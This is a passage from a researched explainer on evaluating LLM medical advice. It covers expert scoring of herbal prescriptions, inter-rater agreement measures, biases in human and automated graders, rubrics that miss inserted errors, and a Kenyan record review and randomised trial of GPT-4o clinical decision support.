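The researchers classed these additions as hallucinations, but their examples compare the models' output with what the physicians wrote, and physicians leave things out. For a patient with palpitations, Doubao-1.6-Thinking added an enlarged left ventricle and a calcified, slightly leaky aortic valve. These details read like a heart ultrasound report, and the records included such tests. If the findings were in the patient's record, the model was more thorough than the physicians. The researchers included the 60 cases with the paper, so others can check.

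The specialised models failed differently, by repeating the same diagnosis or prescription. BianCang gave the diagnosis *feiwei*, a lung disease, in 42 of its 60 answers. The patients included one with kidney disease and one whose breast cancer had spread. HuatuoGPT-2 prescribed the same formula, Tianma Gouteng decoction, 32 times. Both models scored near the bottom, but a low score doesn't show what went wrong, and an expert who sees one *feiwei* answer will mark it as an ordinary misdiagnosis. Someone has to read all of a model's answers together to see the repetition.

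Scores can also miss changes that practitioners consider necessary. Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1's plans for five cases to ten practitioners, who could accept, modify or reject each part. The practitioners accepted 98% of the Western diagnoses, but they accepted only 32% of the medication recommendations and modified 62%. Two experts then scored prescription and medication at 3.45 for the original plans and 3.51 for the edited ones. Either most of the edits were matters of taste, or the scale was too coarse to reflect them. The researchers could have found out by asking the practitioners to mark which edits were essential.

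### Scoring an answer and looking for its errors

The same amount of expert time is more useful when the expert has to name the errors. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement learning for LLM-based explainable TCM prescription recommendation with implicit preferences*, built a small prescribing model from about 3,700 patient records and had two experts review 20 of its answers. One expert scored each answer from 0 to 5, with an average of 3.75, and took 32 minutes, or about a minute and a half per case. The other sorted the errors into wrong diagnosis or analysis, missing key herbs, and redundant herbs, which took 116 minutes, or almost six minutes per case.

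An average of 3.75 suggests that the prescriptions were sound, with a few flaws. The second expert found that most of the errors were in the first steps, diagnosis and analysis. In one case, a patient had a bloated, painful stomach and acid reflux. The model diagnosed disharmony between the liver and stomach, but the experts thought the problem was in the stomach itself. The model proposed about 18 herbs, only five of which were among the 26 the patient's doctor had prescribed.

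The two experts did different jobs, so nobody knows whether they would have agreed. Both worked at the researchers' university. The printed examples also list herbs without doses. The study is weak evidence about the model, but it shows well why marks should come with a list of errors.

Near-perfect scores for reading the tongue call for the same caution. Yang and colleagues showed six models 223 tongue images from a teaching atlas. Two experts scored the answers out of 9, with up to three points each for describing the tongue fully, naming the main disease and identifying the syndrome. Doubao-1.5-Pro averaged 8.99, losing about two points across all 223 images. Gemini 3 averaged 8.98.

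Yet the researchers report that the models often missed or misjudged tooth marks along the tongue's edge, cracks, spots of bleeding under the surface, and how moist the coating was. The researchers don't count these errors for each model, so the two top-scoring models may have made few of them. If those two made many, the experts must have given full marks to incomplete descriptions. A checklist of the visible features in each image would have shown which was the case.

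This also affects how to interpret the physician comparison. In that study, someone had already examined the tongue, felt the pulse and written down the findings. A clinic that asked an LLM to start from a photograph would be giving it a harder task, and the photograph would provide no information about the pulse.

Good writing may also raise a score. Yang and colleagues tested seven models on written cases and on multiple-choice questions from the licensing examination. SparkDesk, a Chinese medical model, came first on the cases, where experts gave it 94% of the marks, and last on the multiple-choice questions, with 75%. The researchers suspect that its professional style concealed gaps in its knowledge, but the two tests measure different skills, so the difference in scores doesn't prove this.

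### What agreement with practice can show

On Xie and colleagues' form, a higher score meant that an answer was closer to what experts expect and to real clinical practice. The experts had the original records and prescriptions in front of them when they scored. DeepSeek-R1's 58 wins are therefore good evidence that its plans look right to senior practitioners, but not that its herbs would help patients recover faster, since no patient took them.

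The same limit applies to the rest of the field's standards. Zhou and colleagues want reviewers to check whether each herb suits its role as sovereign, minister, assistant or courier, but they note that these labels don't establish that a formula works or is safe. A prescription can follow the theory perfectly and still not improve the patient's gastritis. To find out whether it helps, researchers would have to randomly assign patients to receive either the formula or a comparison treatment.

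Prescriptions can score well with experts and still diverge from practice because the experts judged one answer at a time, and a slightly longer formula with some licorice looks reasonable in any single case. The tendency to overprescribe appears only when somebody counts herbs and doses across all 60 cases.

A prescription that differs from a doctor's isn't necessarily wrong, because practice varies so much. Wang and colleagues used an F1 score to measure the overlap between their model's herbs and those the doctors prescribed. An earlier version of the model scored 35% on records from the institutions that had supplied its training data and 11% on 919 records from elsewhere, where doctors treated different illnesses and favoured different herbs. In Xie and colleagues' study, too, the physicians' ingredients varied more from one another than the LLMs' did.

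A fairer test is whether an LLM's prescription falls outside the range of prescriptions that several physicians write for the same patient. With six physicians per case, a reviewer could flag any formula that has more herbs than any of the physicians' formulas, or a higher dose of a shared herb. An incompatible pair of herbs or a dose above the official limit should count as a fault even if a physician's formula has it too.

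Xie and colleagues also had seven junior physicians revise their plans using DeepSeek's suggestions, and the physicians' scores rose by an average of 0.84 points. The paper doesn't report whether their prescriptions also grew longer. If they did, the physicians would have adopted the model's tendency to write longer prescriptions while improving their scores.

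## Testing whether the ratings can be trusted

A rating is useful only if another qualified reviewer would have given roughly the same one. Even then it may be wrong, because a whole panel can share a bias, such as a preference for long answers. Organisers therefore need to measure how closely reviewers agree and check for biases they share.

### Percentage agreement and kappa

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of answers that two reviewers independently rated the same. It can be high even if the reviewers disagree about nearly every bad answer. For example, if two reviewers each accept 90 of the same 100 treatment plans but reject a different 10, they still agree on 80% of the plans.

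| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A accepts** | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| **A rejects** | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 84 plans, which sounds good. But two people who accept 90% of plans would usually agree even if they never read them. By chance alone, both would accept 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the plans and both would reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the reviewers got beyond chance, as a share of how far they could have got:

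kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The 0.11 here reflects real disagreement, since both reviewers rejected only two of the 18 plans that at least one of them rejected. If the hospital had hired only one reviewer, its list of bad plans would have depended mostly on which one it hired.

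Most reviews of current LLMs will look like this example, because most of the answers are good. Percentage agreement then mainly reflects how many good answers there were. Kappa has a different weakness because it depends on a handful of rejected plans. If A and B had still rejected ten plans each, but with four in common, percentage agreement would have risen only from 84% to 88%, while kappa would have tripled to 0.33. Two reviewers who each accepted half of the plans and also agreed on 84% would have a kappa of 0.68. It therefore makes little sense to compare kappas from reviews with very different shares of good answers.

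Organisers can deal with this by publishing the four counts in the table, from which anyone can work out the rest. They can also add weak plans to the sample, so reviewers have more to reject, and exclude those plans from the system's score.

### An audit by two neurologists

In *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), an LLM read clinic notes on children with epilepsy in Uganda and proposed medicines. Two paediatric neurologists independently reviewed 60 visits by 20 patients. The researchers had deliberately included 13 patients for whom the model's proposals had not matched the doctor's prescription, and they didn't tell the neurologists how they had picked the cases.

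The two neurologists accepted the LLM's advice in 104 of 120 judgments (87%), one for 51 of the 60 visits and the other for 53. They agreed with each other on 54 visits (90%), and kappa was 0.57. The published totals imply that both accepted the advice for 49 visits, both rejected it for five, and they split on six. This agreement is far better than that of the invented reviewers, but both neurologists rejected the advice for fewer than half of the 11 visits where at least one did.

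Rajesh and colleagues also report two alternatives to kappa that are less sensitive to lopsided ratings: Gwet's AC1 (0.87) and PABAK (0.80), which assumes that chance agreement is 50%. They are right that kappa seems too low when reviewers accept nearly everything. But the two invented reviewers would get an AC1 of 0.80 and a PABAK of 0.68, even though they agreed on only two of the 18 plans that either of them rejected. Neither measure shows whether reviewers can find bad answers. Negative agreement, the share of all rejections that the other reviewer matched, is a better guide. It was 62.5% in the epilepsy audit and would be 20% in the invented example.

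The 87% also needs careful reading because the model offered three possible drug regimens per visit, and an acceptance doesn't mean that its first choice was right. One neurologist commented, "agree with option three only". The neurologists could also see the treating doctor's actual prescription on the screen, which may have made their judgments more alike.

### The intraclass correlation

Kappa suits two reviewers choosing between a few categories. For a panel giving numerical scores, researchers usually report the intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers rather than from the reviewers. The ICC is close to 1 if all the reviewers score the good answers high and the poor ones low, and close to 0 if the scores depend mostly on who gave them.

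Xie and colleagues calculated it for the five experts who scored LLMs and physicians on prescriptions in traditional Chinese medicine. They used a version called ICC(2,k), which describes the average of all five experts' scores. An average is steadier than any one person's score, so the figure for a single expert is lower. With five experts, the conversion is:

single = average / (5 − 4 × average)

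| What the experts scored | Average of five experts | One expert (calculated) | Average of five, physicians' answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western diagnosis | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Chinese medicine diagnosis | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Prescription | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| How to prepare and take the herbs | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.64 |

The five-expert averages are reliable enough to support the study's main comparisons. If a clinic used the form with only one expert, the scores would be much less reliable. On how to take the herbs, almost two-thirds of the variation in that expert's scores would come from the expert and from noise. Averaging the scores of three experts would give an ICC of about 0.64.

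The last column is lower partly because the ICC depends on how much the answers differ in quality. The LLMs in the study ranged from excellent models to one that gave the same lung diagnosis to most patients, so they were easy to tell apart. The physicians' answers were closer in quality, so the same amount of disagreement between experts lowered the ICC more. The ICC for how to take the herbs was about 0.64 for the physicians' answers alone and 0.65 for the LLMs' answers alone, but 0.75 for all of them together. Xie and colleagues conclude that the experts rated the LLMs more consistently than the physicians, but some of that difference probably comes from including very weak models.

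### What sways a whole panel

Agreement statistics cannot detect a bias that every reviewer shares. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human raters, gives the example of raters who consistently prefer longer answers when length has nothing to do with correctness, which would make their scores reliable but wrong.

There is some evidence that the style of an answer influences clinicians' ratings, though the effect looks modest. *MedArena* (2026) had clinicians compare answers from different LLMs. The answers they preferred had a median length of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the others. After adjusting for other features of style, length no longer mattered, but bold text and lists still did. Adjusting for style barely changed the ranking of the models (the correlation was 0.96), though the model in first place dropped to third. Formatting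 probably can't make a bad model look good, but it can change the order of two models that are close in quality. Organisers can avoid the problem by converting every answer to plain paragraphs.

Confidence is harder to remove, and experts disagree about how much it matters. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, inserted single errors into LLM answers and asked pairs of clinicians whether each error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. Every clinician said that wrong doses could. But the two clinicians agreed on only three of the nine answers that the researchers had made overconfident, and on two of the nine with fabricated evidence. In one answer about hair transplants, the researchers added an invented study of more than 15,000 cases to support a figure that was already correct. A physiotherapist thought this made no difference to the patient's care, while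 a doctor thought it might make the patient more likely to consent. A review form can avoid part of this disagreement by asking reviewers to mark invented sources and unjustified certainty wherever they occur, and to grade the possible harm separately.

Reviewers who recognise an AI's style may also let that affect their scores. Xie and colleagues removed names, but ChatGPT often put explanations in brackets, Gemini added "for reference only" to its treatment advice, and DeepSeek mixed Chinese and English medical terms. An expert could easily have learned these habits after reading a few dozen answers. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared ChatGPT and physicians on questions about medicines. The study was formally blinded, but all three evaluators, who also co-wrote the paper, could reliably tell which answers came from the AI. The physicians did better, and the researchers acknowledge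 that distrust of AI may have contributed.

The result can go the other way. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, 43 licensed mental health clinicians rated replies to a newspaper advice column without being told who had written them. The AI's replies scored 3.45 out of 5 for emotional empathy, compared with 3.05 for the expert's. For scientific quality, the scores were 3.46 and 3.21, a difference that could be due to chance. Nobody can tell from results like these whether the raters preferred the style or the advice.

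Organisers can use the model review form's question about who wrote each answer to test whether reviewers' guesses affect their scores. They can compare the scores of human answers that reviewers mistook for AI with the scores of human answers that reviewers recognised. A large difference may mean that the guesses affected the scores. The answers compared should be of similar length, because a long, thorough human answer is more likely to be mistaken for AI and may also deserve a higher score.

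Finally, experts' ratings depend on the medicine they practise. Rajesh and colleagues found that their LLM's errors followed Western prescribing habits. In one case, a neurologist agreed with the model's reasoning but pointed out that valproate, which Uganda's national formulary provides, is easier to get there than levetiracetam. A reviewer who had worked only in a well-stocked hospital would have had no reason to mention this. Preferences also seem to vary by region. In *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses*, a preliminary survey, physicians in every region preferred the LLMs' answers to those of other physicians, but GPT-4.0 did especially well in Africa and the Asia Pacific region, and Meta AI in Europe. Every panel should include somebody who works where the system will be used, and the rating form should let that person mark advice as sound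 in general but wrong locally.

### Automated graders

Expert review is slow and expensive, so most large benchmarks use automated graders. The grader usually receives the question, the answer and one criterion from the rubric, and decides whether the answer meets it. Software then adds up the points.

In the NOHARM grader, one LLM lists the actions that an answer proposes, matches them to the experts' list for that case, and marks each action on the experts' list as not, partly or fully addressed. Another LLM then checks the matching for mistakes. Wu and colleagues compared the results with 1,410 labels from three physicians. The weighted kappa was 0.80 between the grader and the physicians and 0.78 among the physicians. Weighted kappa counts "partly" against "fully" as a smaller disagreement than "not" against "fully". Using a different LLM for the final check hardly changed the result.

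That is strong evidence that the grader is about as good as another physician at one narrow task, deciding whether an answer contains an action on the list. The test doesn't check whether the list is complete. NOHARM's precision score counts only recommendations that match something on the list, so a dangerous suggestion that nobody listed doesn't lower a system's score.

Automated graders do less well on broader judgments. Bokov and colleagues cite a comparison of five such graders with clinicians on 11 criteria. Even the best grader reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of the criteria, and combining several graders helped little. Bokov and colleagues conclude that researchers should validate a grader separately for each criterion, since a grader that checks facts well may be poor at judging treatment or safety.

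Completeness is a particular worry because many errors are omissions. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) treats it as an open question whether graders can judge completeness as skilled clinicians do. It cites a study in which a grader agreed with people on missing content 89% of the time, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many answers had anything missing. If nine in ten were complete, a grader that always replied "nothing missing" would have agreed 90% of the time.

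Length also affects automated graders, apparently more than it affects clinicians. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the ranking and 0.59 points in the rubric score, for the same question and grader. In longer conversations, the rise was as much as three places. Longer answers may deserve some of this increase because they contain more. But in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), researchers told two models to be concise, answer normally or be detailed, and both models' scores rose with length. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's median answer grew from about 500 to 1,900 characters. A vendor could therefore improve its score by changing one line of the prompt. The researchers also calculated length-adjusted scores, and any review that relies on an automated grader should do the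 same.

A grader may also lack the same knowledge as the system it grades. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of how researchers use these graders, warns that they may hallucinate, overrate the quality of reasoning and share the failures of the models they assess. If neither model has learned that an eGFR of 30 rules out nitrofurantoin, the grader will pass a plan that prescribes it. Graders may also favour models from their own company. Wu and colleagues checked for this by switching to graders from Anthropic and Google, which still gave OpenAI's models the highest ratings. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) adds that such biases can distort a comparison between models even when overall agreement with people looks high. It also notes that nobody knows whether graders can recognise when they have too little information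 to judge. An automated grader should therefore have a "cannot judge" option, and the organisers should check that the grader sometimes uses it.

### How inserted errors escape a rubric

Farrow and colleagues tested whether rubric scores fall when an answer contains a serious mistake. They used LiveMedBench and two benchmarks with physician-written rubrics, HealthBench and HealthBench Professional. For each question, they took an answer from OpenAI's o3 model and made a copy with one error. Two LLMs agreed on which kinds of error could fit the answer, and a third inserted the error, leaving the rest almost unchanged. A wrong dose, for example, could change only about six tokens. Software then checked the size of the edit, and another LLM checked that the error was present and could plausibly affect care. The benchmark's own grader scored both versions against the same rubric.

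| Benchmark | Pairs of answers | Faulty copy scored lower | Same score | Faulty copy scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31% | 58% | 11% |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16% | 77% | 7% |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7% | 89% | 4% |

On all three benchmarks, the most common result was no change at all. The errors were rarely trivial, either. Twelve clinical reviewers looked at a sample of 117 pairs from HealthBench, and 80% of their ratings said that the error could change the diagnosis or management. Their ratings also show that the rubrics missed some of the errors that clinicians were surest about:

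| Inserted error | Clinicians' ratings that it could change care | HealthBench score fell |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a patient to wait who needs care | 100% | 73% |
| Wrong treatment | 94% | 61% |
| Drug that is unsafe for this patient | 94% | 57% |
| Missing step | 94% | 34% |
| Wrong dose | 100% | 20% |
| Wrong threshold, such as a blood pressure target | 100% | 16% |

A wrong dose lowered the score in 20% of pairs and raised it in 12%, which is hardly better than chance. The clinicians' percentages come from only 18 ratings per error type.

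This happens because a rubric covers only what its writers expected. A plan meets the criterion "recommends nitrofurantoin for a bladder infection" whether the dose is 100 mg or 1,000 mg. HealthBench Professional did worst, and it has only about two criteria per question, compared with 11 in HealthBench. More criteria help only if they mention the fact that the error changed. A better grader isn't enough either. When Farrow and colleagues rescored a set of HealthBench answers with two other LLMs as graders, ties were still the most common result.

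This doesn't contradict the kappa of 0.80 for NOHARM's grader, because Wu and colleagues tested whether a grader applies a rubric as a physician would. In the experiment with inserted errors, the graders may well have applied the rubrics correctly, but the rubrics didn't cover the mistake.

The researchers tried two repairs. The first added a criterion for each type of error. This caught 91% of fabricated evidence and 62% of wrong treatments, but it also led the grader to call some real studies fabricated, especially recent ones. The second was a fact-checker that split answers into claims and looked each one up on the web. On 380 pairs where the rubric had given both versions the same score, the fact-checker flagged the inserted error about 78% of the time. It also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers. Nobody had verified those answers, so some of the flags may have been correct,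 but a pharmacist would still have to work through many false alarms.

The errors were artificial, so these results don't tell us how often real mistakes go unnoticed. Even so, a high rubric score proved to be weak evidence that the doses are right, so it can't replace checking them against a formulary.

### When a grader can replace reviewers

*Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* bases the role of automated graders on the stakes of the task. They can be the main judges of low-stakes tasks, such as choosing a chatbot's tone, if their ratings agree with people's and don't shift easily with wording. For medical advice, the review would limit them to supporting experts by screening answers, checking narrow criteria and deciding which cases experts should read first.

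This seems right for treatment plans, except that a hospital could reasonably let a grader work alone when matching answers to a list that experts have already written, after checking the grader on its own cases. That task is narrow, and NOHARM's grader did it as well as a physician. Experts should still read for anything that isn't on the list, such as wrong doses, invented findings and unsafe additions.

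Experts can also correct a grader's totals by reading a small sample. Suppose a grader flags 100 of 1,000 plans as unsafe. Experts read 50 of the flagged plans and confirm that 40 are unsafe. They also read 50 of the 900 plans that passed and find two unsafe ones. The best estimate is then 80 unsafe plans among those flagged and 36 among those that passed, or 116 in all. But the estimate of 36 is based on only two cases, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about four to 120. Most of the uncertainty comes from the plans that passed, so the experts should spend most of their time on those.

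### A short procedure

1. **Pilot.** Plant a few errors, such as a dose ten times too high, among the practice answers that the reviewers score together.
2. **Calibrate.** Give the reviewers a fresh set to score alone. Start the real review only when they catch the planted errors and mostly reject the same answers. Test an automated grader in the same way, one criterion at a time, on 50 to 100 answers that experts have scored.
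3. **Double-rate.** Have two reviewers score every answer independently, in random order and in short sessions. If there are too many, double-rate a random fifth, plus every answer that the first reviewer rejected. Calculate agreement from the random fifth only, because the rejected answers aren't typical. Save all the scores before anyone discusses them.
4. **Adjudicate.** Bring in a third reviewer when the two disagree about safety. If the dispute is over a fact, such as whether a drug is safe at this patient's level of kidney function, look it up. If it is a matter of judgment, as with many of the disputed omissions in the OmitEHR study, record both views.
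5. **Report the disagreement.** Publish the four counts, percentage agreement, and kappa or the ICC, and say whether the ICC describes one reviewer or the average. Give the figures for safety separately. In the example of 100 plans, each reviewer accepted 90%, but only 82% of the plans satisfied both reviewers and 98% satisfied at least one. A hospital deciding whether to use the system needs both of those figures.

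## Following the advice into the clinic

Experts rate an LLM's answer, but its effect on a patient depends on whether a clinician then follows, changes or ignores it. The clinician may catch a wrong dose before the patient gets it, or ignore a useful warning, so that the patient gets no benefit from it. The most detailed evidence on this step comes from 16 clinics in Kenya, where researchers first reviewed patient records and then ran a randomised trial.

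### The record review in Kenya

The clinics belong to Penda Health, a private social enterprise that provides urgent and primary care in Nairobi and neighbouring Kiambu. Clinical officers see most of the patients. They are not physicians, but can diagnose and prescribe after a three-year diploma. From early 2024, they could click a button in the electronic record to send their de-identified notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The LLM returned comments on diagnosis, gaps in the history, tests and treatment. Officers used it in 47% of consultations between July and September 2024.

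In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), 30 Kenyan physicians reviewed a random sample of 1,469 of these consultations. They read the officer's first notes, the LLM's advice and the officer's final notes, so they could trace what the advice had changed. Most records had only one reviewer. The physicians first had to match a reference panel on 30 practice records, but they could pass with up to half of their answers one step off, and all 30 did. The percentages are therefore less certain than the sample size suggests.

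The reviewers judged 99% of the answers to be in line with local guidelines and 86% to be helpful. They also judged 115 answers (7.8%) potentially harmful, 37 of them a major concern and 78 a minor one. Only 14 answers were out of line with the guidelines, so at least 101 of the potentially harmful answers counted as in line. This is partly because "mostly" in line counted as in line. An answer can also agree with a guideline on everything it mentions and still leave out a dangerous diagnosis.

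| Fault | Harmful answers with this fault |
|---|---|
| Unsuitable medicine | 54 |
| Critical diagnosis left out | 37 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 17 |
| Wrong or unsafe dose | 6 |
| Unsuitable test | 3 |
| Advice that didn't fit the local setting | 3 |
| Other | 24 |

Some answers had more than one fault. The officers' own first notes had far more problems of a similar kind. The reviewers had a safety concern about 547 of the 1,469 records (37%), most often an unsuitable medicine or a missing diagnosis. The comparison is a little unfair to the officers, who may not yet have typed everything they had in mind when they clicked the button.

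The reviewers also found hallucinations in 50 answers (3.4%). In 14 of them, the LLM had misread an abbreviation or a drug name. One officer wrote "FGC" for "fair general condition", and the LLM took it to mean "female genital circumcision". Eight answers contradicted the notes, for example by reporting no signs of dehydration when nobody had recorded whether the patient was dehydrated. Another eight misjudged a measurement. For example, the LLM flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although it is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. For the remaining 20, the reviewers didn't explain the fault clearly enough to classify it.

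#### Risks removed and risks added

In the abstract, Agweyu and colleagues write that the LLM "fully mitigated" a risk in the first notes in 118 consultations. Their results section lists 67 risks removed fully and 51 partly, so the abstract should say "fully or partly". The abstract's figure of 12.1% of amended cases (67 of 552) counts only the full removals. Coincidentally, the number of harmful answers that reached the final notes is also 67, but that count combines full and partial cases.

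| | Fully | Partly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk in the first notes that the officer removed after the LLM's advice | 67 | 51 | 118 |
| Harmful LLM advice that appeared in the final notes | 25 | 42 | 67 |

On these counts, the LLM removed more risk than it added, and by a wider margin in the full cases. But harmful advice reached the final notes in 58% of the cases where the LLM gave it, while officers removed only 22% of the risks in their first notes. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that officers were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on beneficial advice.

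This is probably too strong. When the researchers reviewed the major concerns again, they found that most were omissions, such as an answer that endorsed a wrong test or treatment already in the officer's notes. Such a mistake stays in the final notes if the officer does nothing, whereas removing a risk takes an edit, and officers made no changes prompted by the LLM in 62% of consultations. Some of the gap between 58% and 22% may therefore reflect officers' tendency to leave their notes unchanged. Many of the major concerns were also matters of judgment, and a single reviewer raised 10 of the 37.

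The unused good advice is a bigger loss. In 420 consultations, the officer kept to a course that the reviewers considered risky, and in 362 of these the LLM had given helpful guidance. More than five helpful answers went unused for every harmful one that reached the notes. When officers took the advice, it could change the whole consultation. One child came in with a cough and stomach pain, and the LLM pointed to a history of soiling that suggested constipation. The officer then examined the child, diagnosed the bowel problem and prescribed laxatives with a toilet routine.

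Lost trust may explain some of the neglect. In a separate study of the same clinics, officers said they lost confidence in the LLM when it made unsuitable recommendations, such as a drug the clinic couldn't get. If so, a few unsuitable recommendations lead clinicians to ignore good ones.

Penda Health's quality team checked the follow-up records of patients whose officers had received potentially harmful advice and found no resulting injury. But the review had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients did better than they would have without the LLM.

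### The randomised trial

The trial used a new version of the system that officers no longer had to click a button to use. GPT-4o read their notes as they filled them in and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red meaning a critical concern. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 52 officers to work with the system and 51 to work without it. They randomised officers instead of patients because officers would carry what the LLM taught them over to their next patients. This made the trial cluster-randomised, meaning that each officer's patients were assigned as a group.

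Between April and July 2025, 9,691 patients took part, and the main analysis covered 9,347. The researchers phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit without knowing which group they were in. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a hospital or emergency department, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Two physicians from a panel of six independently judged each reported event.

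Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the LLM and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers didn't. Separately, the panel rated the notes from 2,000 consultations.

| Outcome | Odds ratio, LLM against no LLM | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
| Death or hospital admission | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.94 |
| Better-rated diagnosis | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
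| Better-rated notes | 1.68 | 1.24 to 2.27 |
| Better-rated treatment plan | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups. For a rare event such as treatment failure, an odds ratio of 0.77 means about 23% fewer failures with the LLM. The confidence interval is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. For treatment failure it includes 1, so the result could be due to chance. The improvements in ratings are too large and consistent to be due to chance.

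#### Why 2.2% against 2.0% gives an odds ratio below 1

The raw percentages are slightly worse for the LLM, while the odds ratio favours it. This can happen because the odds ratio is adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, and the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At the Pipeline clinic, 585 of 675 patients saw an officer without the LLM, while at Kawangware, 329 of 353 saw an officer who had it.

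An invented example shows the effect. Suppose clinic A has mild cases and clinic B has serious ones:

| | Without the LLM | With the LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 10 of 1,000 failed (1.0%) | 2 of 250 failed (0.8%) |
| Clinic B | 10 of 250 failed (4.0%) | 32 of 1,000 failed (3.2%) |
| Both | 20 of 1,250 failed (1.6%) | 34 of 1,250 failed (2.7%) |

The LLM does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients are in clinic B. Something similar probably happened in the trial, on a smaller scale. The adjusted figure is the better one to use, but a benefit that appears only after adjustment is weak evidence.

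The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics also favoured the LLM, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. The statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, so the 14 results aren't independent. Another small worry is that the study lost contact with 61 patients in the LLM group and 29 in the other. These are only about 1% of patients, but each group had roughly 100 failures, so a few more among the missing patients would matter.

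The LLM probably didn't halve treatment failures, the effect the team designed the trial to detect, but it may have prevented a few. The researchers estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

#### How ratings can improve without a change in outcomes

Part of the answer is that the panel rated notes, and the software let officers copy the LLM's suggestions into them. Some of the better notes may therefore describe the same care in the LLM's words. The prescribing data partly fit this explanation. The trial found no clear difference in how often officers prescribed antibiotics correctly, wrongly gave malaria drugs or started treatment for high blood pressure, though some of these comparisons involved few patients. But antibiotic spending fell by about $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 the LLM cost to run, so the advice had some effect on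 prescriptions.

Officers also didn't follow much of the most urgent advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 918 safe and appropriate and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to any degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the officer's choice was justified in only 284.

The main reason, though, is probably that 98% of patients did well in both groups, which left few failures for better plans to prevent. Suppose half of the plans written without the LLM would get a good rating. With an odds ratio of 1.71, that share rises to 63%, or 13 more good plans per 100 patients. If 2% of those patients would otherwise have failed treatment, and a better plan prevents half of these failures, then failures fall from 20 per 1,000 patients to 18.7. A trial would need about 350,000 patients to detect this reliably, and more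 after accounting for similar results among patients of the same officer. The real effect could be larger, because failures probably cluster among the patients with the worst plans. But the example shows how a trial of 9,691 patients can miss the effect of better plans on outcomes.

Some benefits would also come too late for a 14-day follow-up to detect, such as the strokes that treating high blood pressure prevents years later. The officer has little control over what happens after the visit, such as whether a patient takes the full course of medicine. The clinics already had regular audits and feedback on quality, so they had less room for improvement than a typical public clinic.

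#### What the trial could not detect

The trial recorded 33 serious adverse events (27 hospital admissions and six deaths), and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the LLM. This is reassuring about common harms but is little evidence about rare ones. If the LLM's advice killed or seriously injured one patient in 5,000, there would be a 39% chance of no cases among the 4,693 patients in the LLM group. Even if a case occurred, reviewers would have to recognise it among the other admissions and deaths.

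Agweyu and colleagues also warn against reading the lack of a difference as proof of equal safety, because they hadn't decided in advance how much extra harm would be acceptable. They estimate that detecting modest differences in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial. They treat the result as specific to its time, because GPT-4o is an old model. A newer LLM would probably give better advice, but officers could still ignore it.

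### Good suggestions that physicians leave out

American physicians working on written cases also left out good advice. Besides testing LLMs, Wu and colleagues ran a randomised study in April 2026 with 101 generalist physicians and the NOHARM cases. Each physician wrote management plans for six cases, two with the internet and reference works but no AI, two with a GPT-5.4 chat window, and two with any resources they liked. The researchers varied the order and scored the 606 plans with the NOHARM rubric, which weights each action by the harm of getting it wrong.

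The physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI. Those who used it had an even larger lead over those who didn't, but the physicians chose whether to use it, so more diligent physicians or easier cases could explain some of the lead.

The gains were still modest, and physicians with AI scored below the leading LLMs working alone. Only 72 of the 101 physicians sent the assistant a message, and those who did sent an average of 1.8 per case. Sending more messages wasn't associated with a higher score. The researchers read the conversations and found that GPT-5.4 had proposed many appropriate actions that physicians left out of their plans. Physicians also included good actions that GPT-5.4 hadn't mentioned. If they had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own, the combined plans would have outscored either alone.

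That last result needs some caution, because NOHARM penalises tests of uncertain value only lightly, which favours a long plan that merges two lists. It's also unclear from the study why the physicians left things out. Some may have missed a suggestion, and others may have decided against it or thought it too obvious to write down in a reply to a colleague. But their instructions asked for complete plans, and specialists had rated the omitted actions appropriate, so the omissions probably weren't all deliberate.

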